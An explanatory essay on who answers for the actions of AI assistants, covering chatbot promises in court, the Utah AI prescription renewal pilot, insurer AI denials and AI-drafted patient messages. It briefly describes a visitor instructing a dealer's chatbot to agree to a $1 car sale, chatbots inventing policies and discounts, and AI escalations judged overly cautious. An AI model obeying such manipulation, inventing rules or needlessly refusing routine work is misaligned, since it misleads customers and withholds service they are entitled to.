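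Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a log provides evidence for holding someone to account but does not itself provide a remedy. Of the 63 public papers and documents about AI agents they examined, 37 clearly showed monitoring records, two showed a way to recover from a wrong action, and one showed a way for people to challenge an action. They chose the documents for their technical detail, and 46 were research papers, which often describe systems with no customers. The audit also covers only public documents, so the figures do not show how many hospitals or banks lack these procedures.

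Correction rights help only people who know their record contains an error. Under American health privacy rules, a patient can ask a provider to amend her record. The provider has 60 days to act and can extend this once by 30 days. It may refuse if it considers the entry accurate and complete, and the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. Patients in Britain can use the same right to rectification that applies to bank records.

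A hospital should normally keep a wrong entry and mark it as wrong. If it erased a false penicillin allergy, nobody could later understand why a doctor had chosen a different drug. An assistant with permission to "clean up" records should therefore have no tool that destroys earlier versions.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A promise can also commit a company to something nobody there meant to accept. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the lower fare within a week, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

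*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it had been careless in making the statement, and that reasonable reliance on it had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

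Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. The tribunal replied that customers have no reason to know which part of a website is accurate, or to check one part against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never supplied them, so a company that has clear terms and prepares its case better might have more success.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02 Canadian dollars. The award was apparently $10 too low, because the tribunal calculated the damages from a total fare of $1,630.36, but the two fares it lists add up to $1,640.36.

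The decision compensates a customer for a careless statement. It does not hold that the chatbot made a contract, and it binds no other court. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. Still, the reasoning uses ordinary legal principles that exist in many countries. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that an English court would approach a similar dispute in much the same way, but describes the effect of warnings and disclaimers as unsettled.

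As with wrongly quoted prices, software that copied the official wording into the reply would have protected Moffatt better than an approval requirement for refunds. Air Canada could also have required an employee to confirm any promise that departed from its policy.

### Promises that courts did not enforce

In Smith v. Substack, a federal court in California rejected a claim based on a chatbot's assurances. Smith had sent the publishing platform Substack 20 to 30 emails about unflattering posts and received no answer. He then asked its support chatbot whether the company responded to complaints, and the chatbot repeatedly told him that it did. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024) explains that the court found the promise too vague, since the chatbot never said how or when Substack would respond. Smith had also not shown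 that he spent substantial effort or money because of the promise. Moffatt's case was stronger on both points, since it involved a 90-day deadline and the purchase of two airline tickets.

In a better-known case from December 2023, a visitor to a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with everything customers said and to call each answer legally binding. He then offered one dollar for a Tahoe, a large SUV. The chatbot agreed, but the dealer did not hand over a car, and no court enforced the offer. HotHardware's *Airline Ordered To Pay Passenger Attending Funeral After Chatbot Lies About Fare* mentions such deals as a sign that language models lack the guardrails for customer service.

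The visitor would probably have lost. Contract law does not usually require a fair price, but a buyer cannot enforce an offer he knows is a mistake, and this buyer had written the mistake himself. A plausible error is more dangerous for the dealer. If the chatbot had offered a $60,000 Tahoe for $54,000, an honest customer could have thought it was a year-end discount and sold her old car because she relied on the offer.

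McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) uses the example of a man whose dog fetches beer on his account. When the dog starts making unauthorised trips, the man still has to pay, because he has used the dog to make contracts. McDermott says that whether a chatbot can bind a company depends on whether customers reasonably understand that the company has authorised it to make or accept offers. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* considers the same question for the British chatbot that invented an 80% discount code. The checkout had rejected the code before the customer paid a deposit, which gave him good reason to doubt the chatbot's authority.

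### Rulings in Germany and China

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held Aesthetify, which offers Botox and other cosmetic treatments, responsible for its chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, according to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*. The chatbot had wrongly described the company's doctors as specialists. According to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company admitted the error, called it a regrettable technical oversight and changed the chatbot, but would not sign an undertaking to stop. The association then sued. The case concerns misleading advertising, so it does not decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

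The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result. In June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose AI app about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan. According to Sixth Tone, the court ruled that an AI has no legal status of its own and cannot express a binding intention, and that the developer had not authorised it to speak for the company.

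Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG writes that the claim failed and the judgment is final. She dates the judgment to January 2026, while Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) gives 29 December 2025. Liang also writes that Chinese courts ask whether the provider was at fault, so an error alone does not make the provider liable, and that clear warnings to users matter.

The two outcomes can be reconciled because the chatbots had different roles. The Chinese app's developer was not selling university places, and no one could reasonably think it had decided to pay people for catching mistakes. Aesthetify put its chatbot on its own website to describe its own services. A shop's assistant is much more like Aesthetify's, so the shop should not rely much on the Hangzhou outcome. Regulators may also act even where there is no contract. Katie Hass, director of Utah's consumer protection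 division, told KSL that "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deceptive practices there.

### Contracts made by software

American law has recognized for decades that software can form a contract without human review. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law, is in force in the District of Columbia and every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it. Proskauer says AI assistants arguably fit this definition.

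Under section 14, as reproduced in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or read the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form one, for instance when a shopper clicks a button she knows will complete a purchase. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A company therefore cannot escape a contract merely by showing that no employee saw it. It can still rely on other rules of contract law, including mistake, which the Chevrolet dealer could have used as a defense.

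Section 10, which the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* reproduces, protects people from some slips of their own. Suppose a shopper types 1,000 boxes when she wants 100, and the shop's assistant takes the order without giving her a chance to correct it. She can undo the purchase if she

- promptly tells the shop about the error and that she did not mean to be bound,
- takes reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroys them if the shop asks, and
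- has not used the goods or benefited from them.

The shop cannot remove this right in its terms. But if the assistant first displays "1,000 boxes, $4,000" and asks her to confirm, she has had a chance to correct the mistake and can no longer cancel under section 10. The confirmation screen therefore protects both her from the mistake and the shop from a cancelled order.

The section leaves two large gaps. It covers an individual's error in dealing with the other side's software, so a mistake by the shop's own assistant falls under the general law. It also fits poorly when the shopper's assistant makes the mistake. In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and her AI tool orders 101 two-packs. UETA generally attributes the order to her as the tool's user. She might then seek compensation from the tool's developer, but its terms of service will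 probably exclude that. She would do better to have her assistant show her the basket before it pays.

### Opening, changing and waiving

When a customer asks to open a savings account on published terms, the bank has already approved those terms, so the assistant needs only her confirmation. If the assistant changes a term for her, someone with authority at the bank must also agree. If a renewal changes the price or length of a contract, such as a year of insurance going from $600 to $840, the customer must confirm again unless she has already agreed to that change.

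An assistant can also invent a restriction. In April 2025, a support bot at Cursor, which makes programming software, told users about a nonexistent policy limiting them to one device, and the company disowned it, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). A customer who believed such a message might pay for a second subscription or give up a service she was entitled to. She would not know to complain, so the company would have no complaint to investigate.

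Messages that waive a right need the most careful wording. Suppose a shopper has a valid claim for $600 after a faulty washing machine floods her kitchen, and the retailer's assistant offers a $50 voucher "to resolve the matter". If accepting the voucher ends her claim, the message must state this and name the claim. An employee should handle the settlement, because the assistant works for the retailer and she may not know what her claim is worth. A company can also waive its own right, as when a lender's assistant tells a borrower she can skip a payment. Staff should approve that promise, and the software should record it in the loan system at the same time. Otherwise, the lender may later report her as delinquent for skipping the payment.

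### Misspellings and cancelled subscriptions

An AI assistant can often correct an obvious misspelling in a customer's record without confirmation. If an address reads "Lodnon", the assistant can change it to "London", keep the old value and tell the customer, because letters will still go to the same house. It should get confirmation before changing house number 12 to 21, which also swaps only two characters but could send the customer's bank card to a stranger.

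The assistant should ask a customer before correcting the spelling of her name or email address. "Smyth" is a common surname as well as a possible typo for "Smith", and changing it could make her payments fail a name check or attach another person's file to hers. Changing one letter of an email address can send her statements to a different inbox, so the assistant should treat that correction as a change of contact details. If the old address never worked because of the typo, the confirmation can go to her phone.

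Asking a customer to confirm that she wants to cancel a subscription can harm her. If she has only one subscription with a company and writes "Cancel my subscription", she has already confirmed the cancellation. If the assistant asks whether she is sure, offers a discount and then asks for her reasons, she may give up and be charged for another month. American law requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the Federal Trade Commission's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

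When a customer asks to cancel a service, the assistant should cancel at once and send her a message with the end date and a link to undo the cancellation. It should ask first only if cancelling would have a consequence she may not know about, such as losing ten years of stored photographs or owing a $120 fee for leaving early. A single question that states the consequence is enough. If she closes the chat without answering, her silence doesn't count as agreement, so the company benefits by continuing to charge her. The company can correct for this by emailing her the question and, if she says yes within a week, dating the cancellation from her first request.

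## Prescriptions, medical orders and coverage decisions

A medical order is an instruction to treat, test or stop treating a patient. A prescription is an order to a pharmacist, and "stop the blood thinner two days before surgery" is an order to a nurse. A coverage decision determines whether an insurer pays. A wrong entry in a patient's record may do no harm for years, but staff usually carry out an order within hours.

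### From suggestion to signature

Suppose a hospital patient has low potassium. An AI assistant can suggest a supplement and leave the doctor to choose the drug and dose. It can also prepare an order for "potassium chloride, 40 milliequivalents by mouth", which nurses cannot act on until the doctor signs it. If the assistant could also sign the order, it would go straight to the pharmacy and the ward.

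A prepared order influences the doctor more than a suggestion does. A doctor who would otherwise have worked out the dose herself may only check that the one on the screen looks normal. The screen should therefore show the dose beside the patient's potassium result, kidney function and any potassium already given.

A licensed clinician's signature gives the pharmacist or nurse legal authority to act. It also identifies someone who has judged the order right for this patient, can answer questions about it, and may lose their licence for careless prescribing. If software adds a doctor's name automatically, the pharmacist or nurse has authority to act on an order that no clinician has judged right for the patient.

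### The Utah renewal pilot

AI tools shouldn't practise medicine on their own, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times, according to HealthDay. Utah's pilot with Doctronic is the strongest test of that view so far because it covers prescription renewals, which clinicians often treat as routine. A renewal authorises more of a drug that a clinician has already chosen. Mello explains in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that only licensed prescribers can renew a prescription, which generally excludes pharmacists. A pharmacist can dispense a refill that the prescriber has already authorised, though news reports often use "refill" to mean either a refill or a renewal.

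State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, signed in October 2025, runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more months.

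The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, depression and asthma. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short antibiotic courses and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, since the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and the office names a kidney test in the same memorandum as relevant to renewing it.

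After members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards criticised some of the choices, the office proposed removing flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, and adding checks for several other drugs. Before renewing apixaban, a blood thinner, the AI would have to ask about unusual bruising, bleeding, new painkillers such as ibuprofen, and planned procedures. If the patient answered "yes" to any of these, the case would go to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists one drug as removed, while HealthDay reports two.

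The AI must also hand a case to a physician if it finds conflicting information, the case is too complex, or the drug may be causing complications. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or remotely.

### What the reviewing physicians found

Seven months after Doctronic's AI prescription renewal pilot launched in Utah, physicians were still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the state's published results from the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with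 AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and the first physician would question about 65 of them. A second physician reviewed the questioned cases. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the AI's recommendations, so neither accepted about 22 of the 720. This is a lenient measure, because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned and might have objected to some of the other 655.

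The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who agreed with 69% of these escalations and considered 31% overly cautious. The state's office called the caution welcome in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would help some patients get their medicine sooner, but the company would have to repeat the safety review because the earlier agreement rates were measured on the more cautious version.

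The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent evaluation. According to the state's slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The comparison is fair, but it does not measure accuracy, because the physicians had only the information the AI had gathered.

The planned first phase is also too small to rule out rare harms. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 causes serious harm. If 250 patients receive one renewal each, there is a 78% chance that none of them is seriously harmed. After the next 1,000 patients, the chance of no serious case is still 29%. The system may be very safe, but the lack of reported serious incidents in the first three months does not rule out that it would injure many people if millions used it.

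The second phase should be more informative, because the AI will send renewals before a physician sees them. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will then sample 10% of cases, although the agreement requires physicians to review them all. If ten of 1,000 renewals were wrong, a full review could find all ten, but a 10% sample would include one on average.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

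Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy preserves patients' right to sue the company. But the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, so the limit would have been $200 for almost everyone. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The state's slides list updated terms among the improvements.

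Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. Insurance can compensate an injured patient, but it does not replace a clinician's fear of losing her licence. The state's licensing division agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal by the AI if she had no direct contact with the patient.

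In a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, which TechTarget summarises, Mello called the contract murky about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

### Missed doses and missed warnings

Supporters of the pilot argue that patients are harmed when they cannot get a renewal. Medical Economics (2026) quotes an argument that someone who runs out of blood pressure pills and cannot see a doctor for three weeks may skip doses and have a higher risk of stroke. An estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Preliminary figures from the state's Office of Professional Licensure Review (OPLR) show a 14% fall in primary care physicians per head between 2020 and 2024. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026)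 reports that an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035.

Mello adds that emailed renewal requests give prescribers unpaid work on top of a heavy administrative load, and that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little. She thinks the pilot deserves thoughtful analysis rather than outright dismissal.

The estimates of possible benefit are much weaker than the evidence that appointments are scarce. A memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites research linking missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes patients who cannot afford the medicine. Faster renewals would not help those patients pay, and would not help people who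 stop taking a drug because of side effects. About three months after launch, the office had no robust evidence of benefit because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, which learned of the agreement only after the system was live, argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. A patient who keeps renewing without that reassessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or rash, which a clinician has to judge as caused by the drug or not.

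Utah refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that a physician was already reviewing every renewal. This answers the board's concern about the first phase but not about the later ones, when most renewals will go out without prior review.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, opposes that step until independent evidence shows it is safe. It argues that agreement rates alone do not establish safety and wants researchers to test for missed problems, wrong refusals and worse results in some groups of patients. It warns that physicians may trust the AI too readily, which would raise agreement without making the renewals safer.

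Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The office cites this as a precedent for renewing prescriptions with limited information. But it also concedes in its memorandum that a pharmacist can talk to the patient in person and may know their history, and that long-term records matter most in chronic illness. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or have a free video appointment, but did not make either compulsory. Keeping both optional protects access for people with no regular doctor, though their records are also the most likely to have gaps.

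The pilot has so far given good evidence that an AI can prepare most renewals in a form that physicians accept. But a physician also approved each one, so the pilot has not yet tested renewals without physician approval.

### Orders in a simulated record system

Most medical orders are less predictable than renewals. MedAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark by Jiang, Black and colleagues at Stanford, tests a wider range of tasks in a simulated electronic record system with 100 realistic patient profiles. Half of its 300 physician-written tasks require only looking up information, such as a patient's latest blood sugar. The other half require entering something in the record, such as a blood pressure reading, a test order or a referral to a surgeon.

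In one task, the model must find a patient's magnesium result and, if it is low, submit a valid order for a replacement dose, using a scale in the instructions. If the record has no result from the past 24 hours, the model should order nothing.

The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks. It succeeded on 85.33% of the information tasks but only 54% of the write tasks, so a model that reads records well may still be poor at changing them. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the opposite pattern, succeeding on 52.67% of the information tasks and 71.33% of the write tasks.

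Common errors included calls in the wrong format and full sentences where the task required a single number. The benchmark counts these as failures, just like a wrong dose, so the scores do not measure how dangerous the models were. A hospital system would reject a badly formatted order, but a correctly formatted order for ten times the right dose might reach a patient.

Those models are now old. In *MedAgentBench v2* (2026), Chen, Postelnik and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 better instructions and tools designed for the record system, and it completed about nine in ten of the original tasks. Adding a memory of earlier mistakes raised the success rate further. The improvement suggests that many of the first models' errors were fixable, though a memory built from similar tasks may help less with an unfamiliar order. The tasks also supply the medical rule, such as the magnesium scale, so success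 on them doesn't show that an assistant would notice a patient for whom the rule is wrong.

### A stable patient and an urgent order

A 58-year-old man has taken the same dose of atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for four years. He saw his doctor five months ago and takes no other drugs. A physician would almost always sign his renewal, so making him wait for the signature probably protects him very little.

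A prescriber can approve renewals in advance through a standing protocol that names the drug, the dose, the patients it covers and the longest acceptable time since their last visit. The assistant could then renew a prescription within the protocol without asking, and the software would hold any other request for the prescriber. Where possible, the conditions should rely on the medical record rather than the patient's answers, because a patient may forget to mention a new drug.

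The same protocol would be unsafe for an older patient on apixaban whose kidneys may have got worse since her last blood test. Her physician should decide whether to renew the prescription, but a gap in treatment could cause a clot. The assistant could arrange a new test and ask her pharmacist about an emergency supply in the meantime. That would keep her on the drug without giving the AI authority to renew it for 90 days.

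Waiting for a signature can be more dangerous when an order is urgent. Suppose an AI assistant detects a fever and falling blood pressure in a patient who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It prepares an order for antibiotics, but the doctor on duty is in the operating theatre. A long delay could kill the patient, but so could an antibiotic she is severely allergic to.

The hospital should have planned for this before it started using the assistant. The software could alert a second doctor after five minutes, and either doctor could approve the order by telephone. Meanwhile, a nurse could check the patient's allergies and start any treatment that the hospital's emergency protocol allows. If the hospital wants antibiotics to begin before a doctor answers, its physicians can add them to that protocol and specify the drug, dose and exclusions. Blocking orders can also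 be dangerous. Researchers ended a trial of one hard stop early after it delayed treatment for four patients.

### When an insurer's software refuses to pay

American insurers often require prior authorisation, which is their approval before a patient receives an expensive scan, drug or nursing home stay. A refusal doesn't cancel the doctor's order, but a patient who cannot pay for a $9,000 treatment herself will probably go without it.

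Many laws treat approval and denial differently because mistakes in each harm different people. The insurer usually loses money if software wrongly approves a scan, but a patient may lose the chance to catch a disease early if it wrongly denies one. A denial by software, unlike an approval, also overrules the clinician who ordered the treatment, so a second clinician should at least look at the patient's case first.

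California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history. The law does not ban automatic approvals in the same way. The restriction on delay matters because a month's wait can harm a patient as much as a refusal. Texas has since barred automated systems from making adverse determinations, even in part, and Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually.

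Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits, have similar duties under federal rules. They must consider each patient's circumstances, and a physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review a medical-necessity denial before the plan issues it. Guidance from 2024 lets plans use algorithms, such as software that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. However, a plan cannot end payment based on that prediction alone. It must assess whether the patient has recovered enough for that care to end.

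Automatic approvals still need limits. Once a Medicare Advantage plan approves a service in advance, it generally cannot refuse payment later by calling the service unnecessary, unless it has good cause or evidence of fraud. If its software wrongly approves 2,000 scans at $900 each, the plan owes $1.8 million. An unnecessary operation can also injure the patient. Staff should approve the software's rules and check samples of its approvals.

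### Lawsuits over denials

In a lawsuit filed in 2023, the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to stop paying for care that patients' doctors considered necessary. They claim that more than 90% of appeals succeed but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 would succeed, which suggests that appeals would correct very few of the errors. The 90% rate may not hold for all denials, since patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

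UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the plaintiffs pursue two based on their insurance contracts. The court has not decided whether the denials were wrong.

Requiring a doctor to sign each denial does little to protect patients if the doctor does not read the case. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a system called PxDx to help refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes ProPublica's account of the system, and in 2025 a federal court in California let part of a lawsuit over PxDx proceed.

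### Medicare's WISeR model

Original Medicare, which the government runs, has seldom required prior authorisation. In January 2026 Medicare began a six-year trial in six states called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. A licensed clinician has to review any request before the company refuses it. The doctor or hospital can then resubmit the request as often as necessary. They can also skip prior authorisation, but the company will then review the claim before Medicare pays.

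The companies receive a share of the spending their reviews avoid. If that share were 10%, a company would earn $2,000 by refusing a $20,000 treatment. Medicare adjusts the payments for the quality of the company's work, which reduces this incentive but does not remove it. The clinician who reviews a refusal may also depend on the company for her income. Medicare could have clinicians with no financial tie to the company re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed.

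## Messages to customers, patients and third parties

When an insurer refuses to pay for a scan, the patient usually learns of it from a letter or a message in an app. Sending that notice is a separate write action, and it can go wrong even if the decision was right, for instance if the letter goes to her former husband's address. The recipient cannot unread a message, and may learn something private about somebody else or act on a mistake before anyone notices it.

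In February 2026 a hospice told a California woman that her 92-year-old mother had died. She told her father, her mother's husband of 74 years, then within hours found her mother watching television at the care home. The hospice had called the wrong family after another patient's death, according to KTVU's *South Bay family mistakenly told 92-year-old relative had died at healthcare facility*. A person made that call, but an AI assistant that picked the wrong contact would have caused the same distress before anyone could correct the mistake.

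Approving every delivery update would be impractical, so an institution should decide which messages need confirmation by considering what the recipient might do if a message is wrong, who else could read it, and how many people will get it.

### Six kinds of message

| Message | Example | Main danger | Confirmation before sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | "Your refund will arrive on Friday" | The customer relies on a wrong answer | None for facts copied from a record; staff approval for medical advice or exceptions to policy |
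| Reminder | "Your appointment is on Tuesday at 10:15" | Someone else reads it, or the time is wrong | Staff approve the template once |
| Notice with legal effect | A letter ending an insurance policy | A deadline starts, or fails to start | Staff approve the decision and the wording |
| Marketing | An offer of a new credit card | It reaches people who asked not to receive offers | Staff approve the text and the mailing list |
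| Debt collection | A request to pay an overdue $180 | It harasses the debtor or reveals the debt to her family | Staff approve the wording and the contact schedule |
| Disclosure to a third party | A patient's records sent to her employer | The recipient has no right to the information | The person concerned, or an employee who has checked the legal basis |

One message can belong to several of these kinds. If a bank's assistant answers a question about a late payment and adds that the gold card has no fee this year, its reply is also marketing. An adverse action notice is a letter with legal effect, and a wrong reason in it can put the lender in breach of the law even if the refusal of credit was justified.

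An assistant can disclose information to a third party while doing something else, so these disclosures are easy to miss. Suppose a customer emails her bank about a mortgage and copies in her estate agent. If the assistant replies to everyone and mentions that she has £64,000 in savings, the agent learns how much more she could pay. Software can prevent this by comparing every address on the reply with the customer's record and removing any that she has not authorised.

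### Fixed templates and free text

A fixed template limits what an assistant can get wrong. Suppose a dental clinic's template reads "Your appointment with [dentist] is on [date] at [time]." The assistant chooses the template and the patient, and ordinary software fills the gaps from the booking system. Before sending, the software checks that the appointment still exists, that the date is in the future and that the phone number belongs to this patient. An employee approves the wording once, and that approval covers later reminders.

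An assistant writing free text can add a sentence that nobody has checked. "Please don't eat beforehand" is sensible before some operations but could endanger a diabetic patient coming only for a check-up. Software can check a date against the booking system, but the system has no field to check this advice against. Free text is still useful for questions that no template covers. The assistant can write the explanation while software inserts the names, dates and amounts, which leaves a reviewer less to check.

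Even a template can do harm when a company sends it to thousands of people. Suppose a bank plans to message 20,000 customers and would give 5% of them the wrong interest rate. It could send 100 messages first and wait for complaints. About five would be wrong, but if only one in ten customers who get a wrong message complains, the bank has a 39% chance of receiving any complaints. If an employee instead checks 100 randomly chosen messages against the customers' accounts before any go out, the chance that at least one of them is wrong exceeds 99%.

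### The MaineHealth letters

Because of a computer error, the American hospital group MaineHealth sent condolence letters to 531 living patients on 20 October 2025. Each letter explained how the patient's next of kin could settle the estate. MaineHealth blamed the system that generates its estate vendor letters, according to ABC News' *Maine health system accidentally sends letters to more than 500 patients* (2025). Becker's *MaineHealth mistakenly sends death notices to 531 patients* gives the same number, but Baehr (2025), writing for Fox News, puts it at 521. Baehr adds that the letters went out through an outside vendor's system, as part of an automated process for notifying estates. None of these accounts reports that a language model was involved.

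MaineHealth said that its medical records never listed these patients as deceased. Unlike the Barclays case, where Mrs T's record was wrong, the error arose somewhere between the records and the letters. MaineHealth did not explain how the system selected living patients.

An employee who read the letters one by one would probably have approved them, because a condolence letter to a living patient looks the same as any other. To catch the error, she would have had to open the patient's record. Software could check the records for every letter and hold any whose addressee has no recorded death. According to MaineHealth's account of its records, that check would have held all 531 letters. A limit on volume might also have helped. If a hospital group normally sends ten such letters a day, a batch of several hundred should wait until an employee finds out why there are so many.

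MaineHealth sent apologies to everyone affected. An apology can correct the facts, but it cannot undo the effect of the first letter on, for example, a patient's husband who may have opened it while she was out.

A similar mistake occurred in January 2021, when Saint Alphonsus, a health system in Idaho, wrote to patients about an email security incident and credit monitoring. According to ABC News, a fault in the mail merge, which inserts personal details into a standard letter, produced letters that said the recipients were dead. Some patients may reasonably have dismissed the whole letter, including the information they needed. Saint Alphonsus said the fault did not occur on its own premises, so a hospital that uses an outside mailing company should check the finished letters as well as the list it supplies.

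Given the same list, an AI assistant would have written a kind, fluent letter to each living patient, so better writing alone would not have solved either problem.

### AI-drafted replies to patients

Many clinics now use a language model to draft replies to patients' online portal messages. A clinician can send the draft, edit it or write a new reply, so every message should have staff approval. More than 100 American health systems were using generative AI for their clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

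An early simulation raised doubts about how much the clinician's approval adds. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, asked six radiation oncologists to answer questions from invented cancer patients, and then to edit GPT-4's answers until they were fit to send. Each doctor handled 26 of the study's 100 scenarios, for a total of 156 assessments. In 11 of these (7.1%), the doctor thought the unedited draft risked severe harm, and in one (0.6%) the doctor thought it risked death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or what the patient should do about it.

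The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies. The drafts contained more general education and were less likely to tell the patient to come in. Agreement between doctors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.10 to 0.52. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting the model's assessment instead of using the model to express their own, though more consistent advice might be an improvement. The harm figures cover only unedited drafts, so they do not measure how many dangerous statements remained after editing.

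A 2025 experiment in the journal npj Digital Medicine tested this more directly. Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-generated drafts to review. Four contained significant errors:

- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
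- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug.

Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the ketoacidosis, and at least 13 missed each of the other three errors. Altogether, they missed at least 54 of 80 chances to catch an error. Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. One physician corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 90% of the participants said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use, according to Medical Economics.

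These physicians knew that no real patient was waiting, so they may have been less careful than usual. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and if faulty drafts are much rarer in a real clinic, a busy physician there has even less reason to expect an error.

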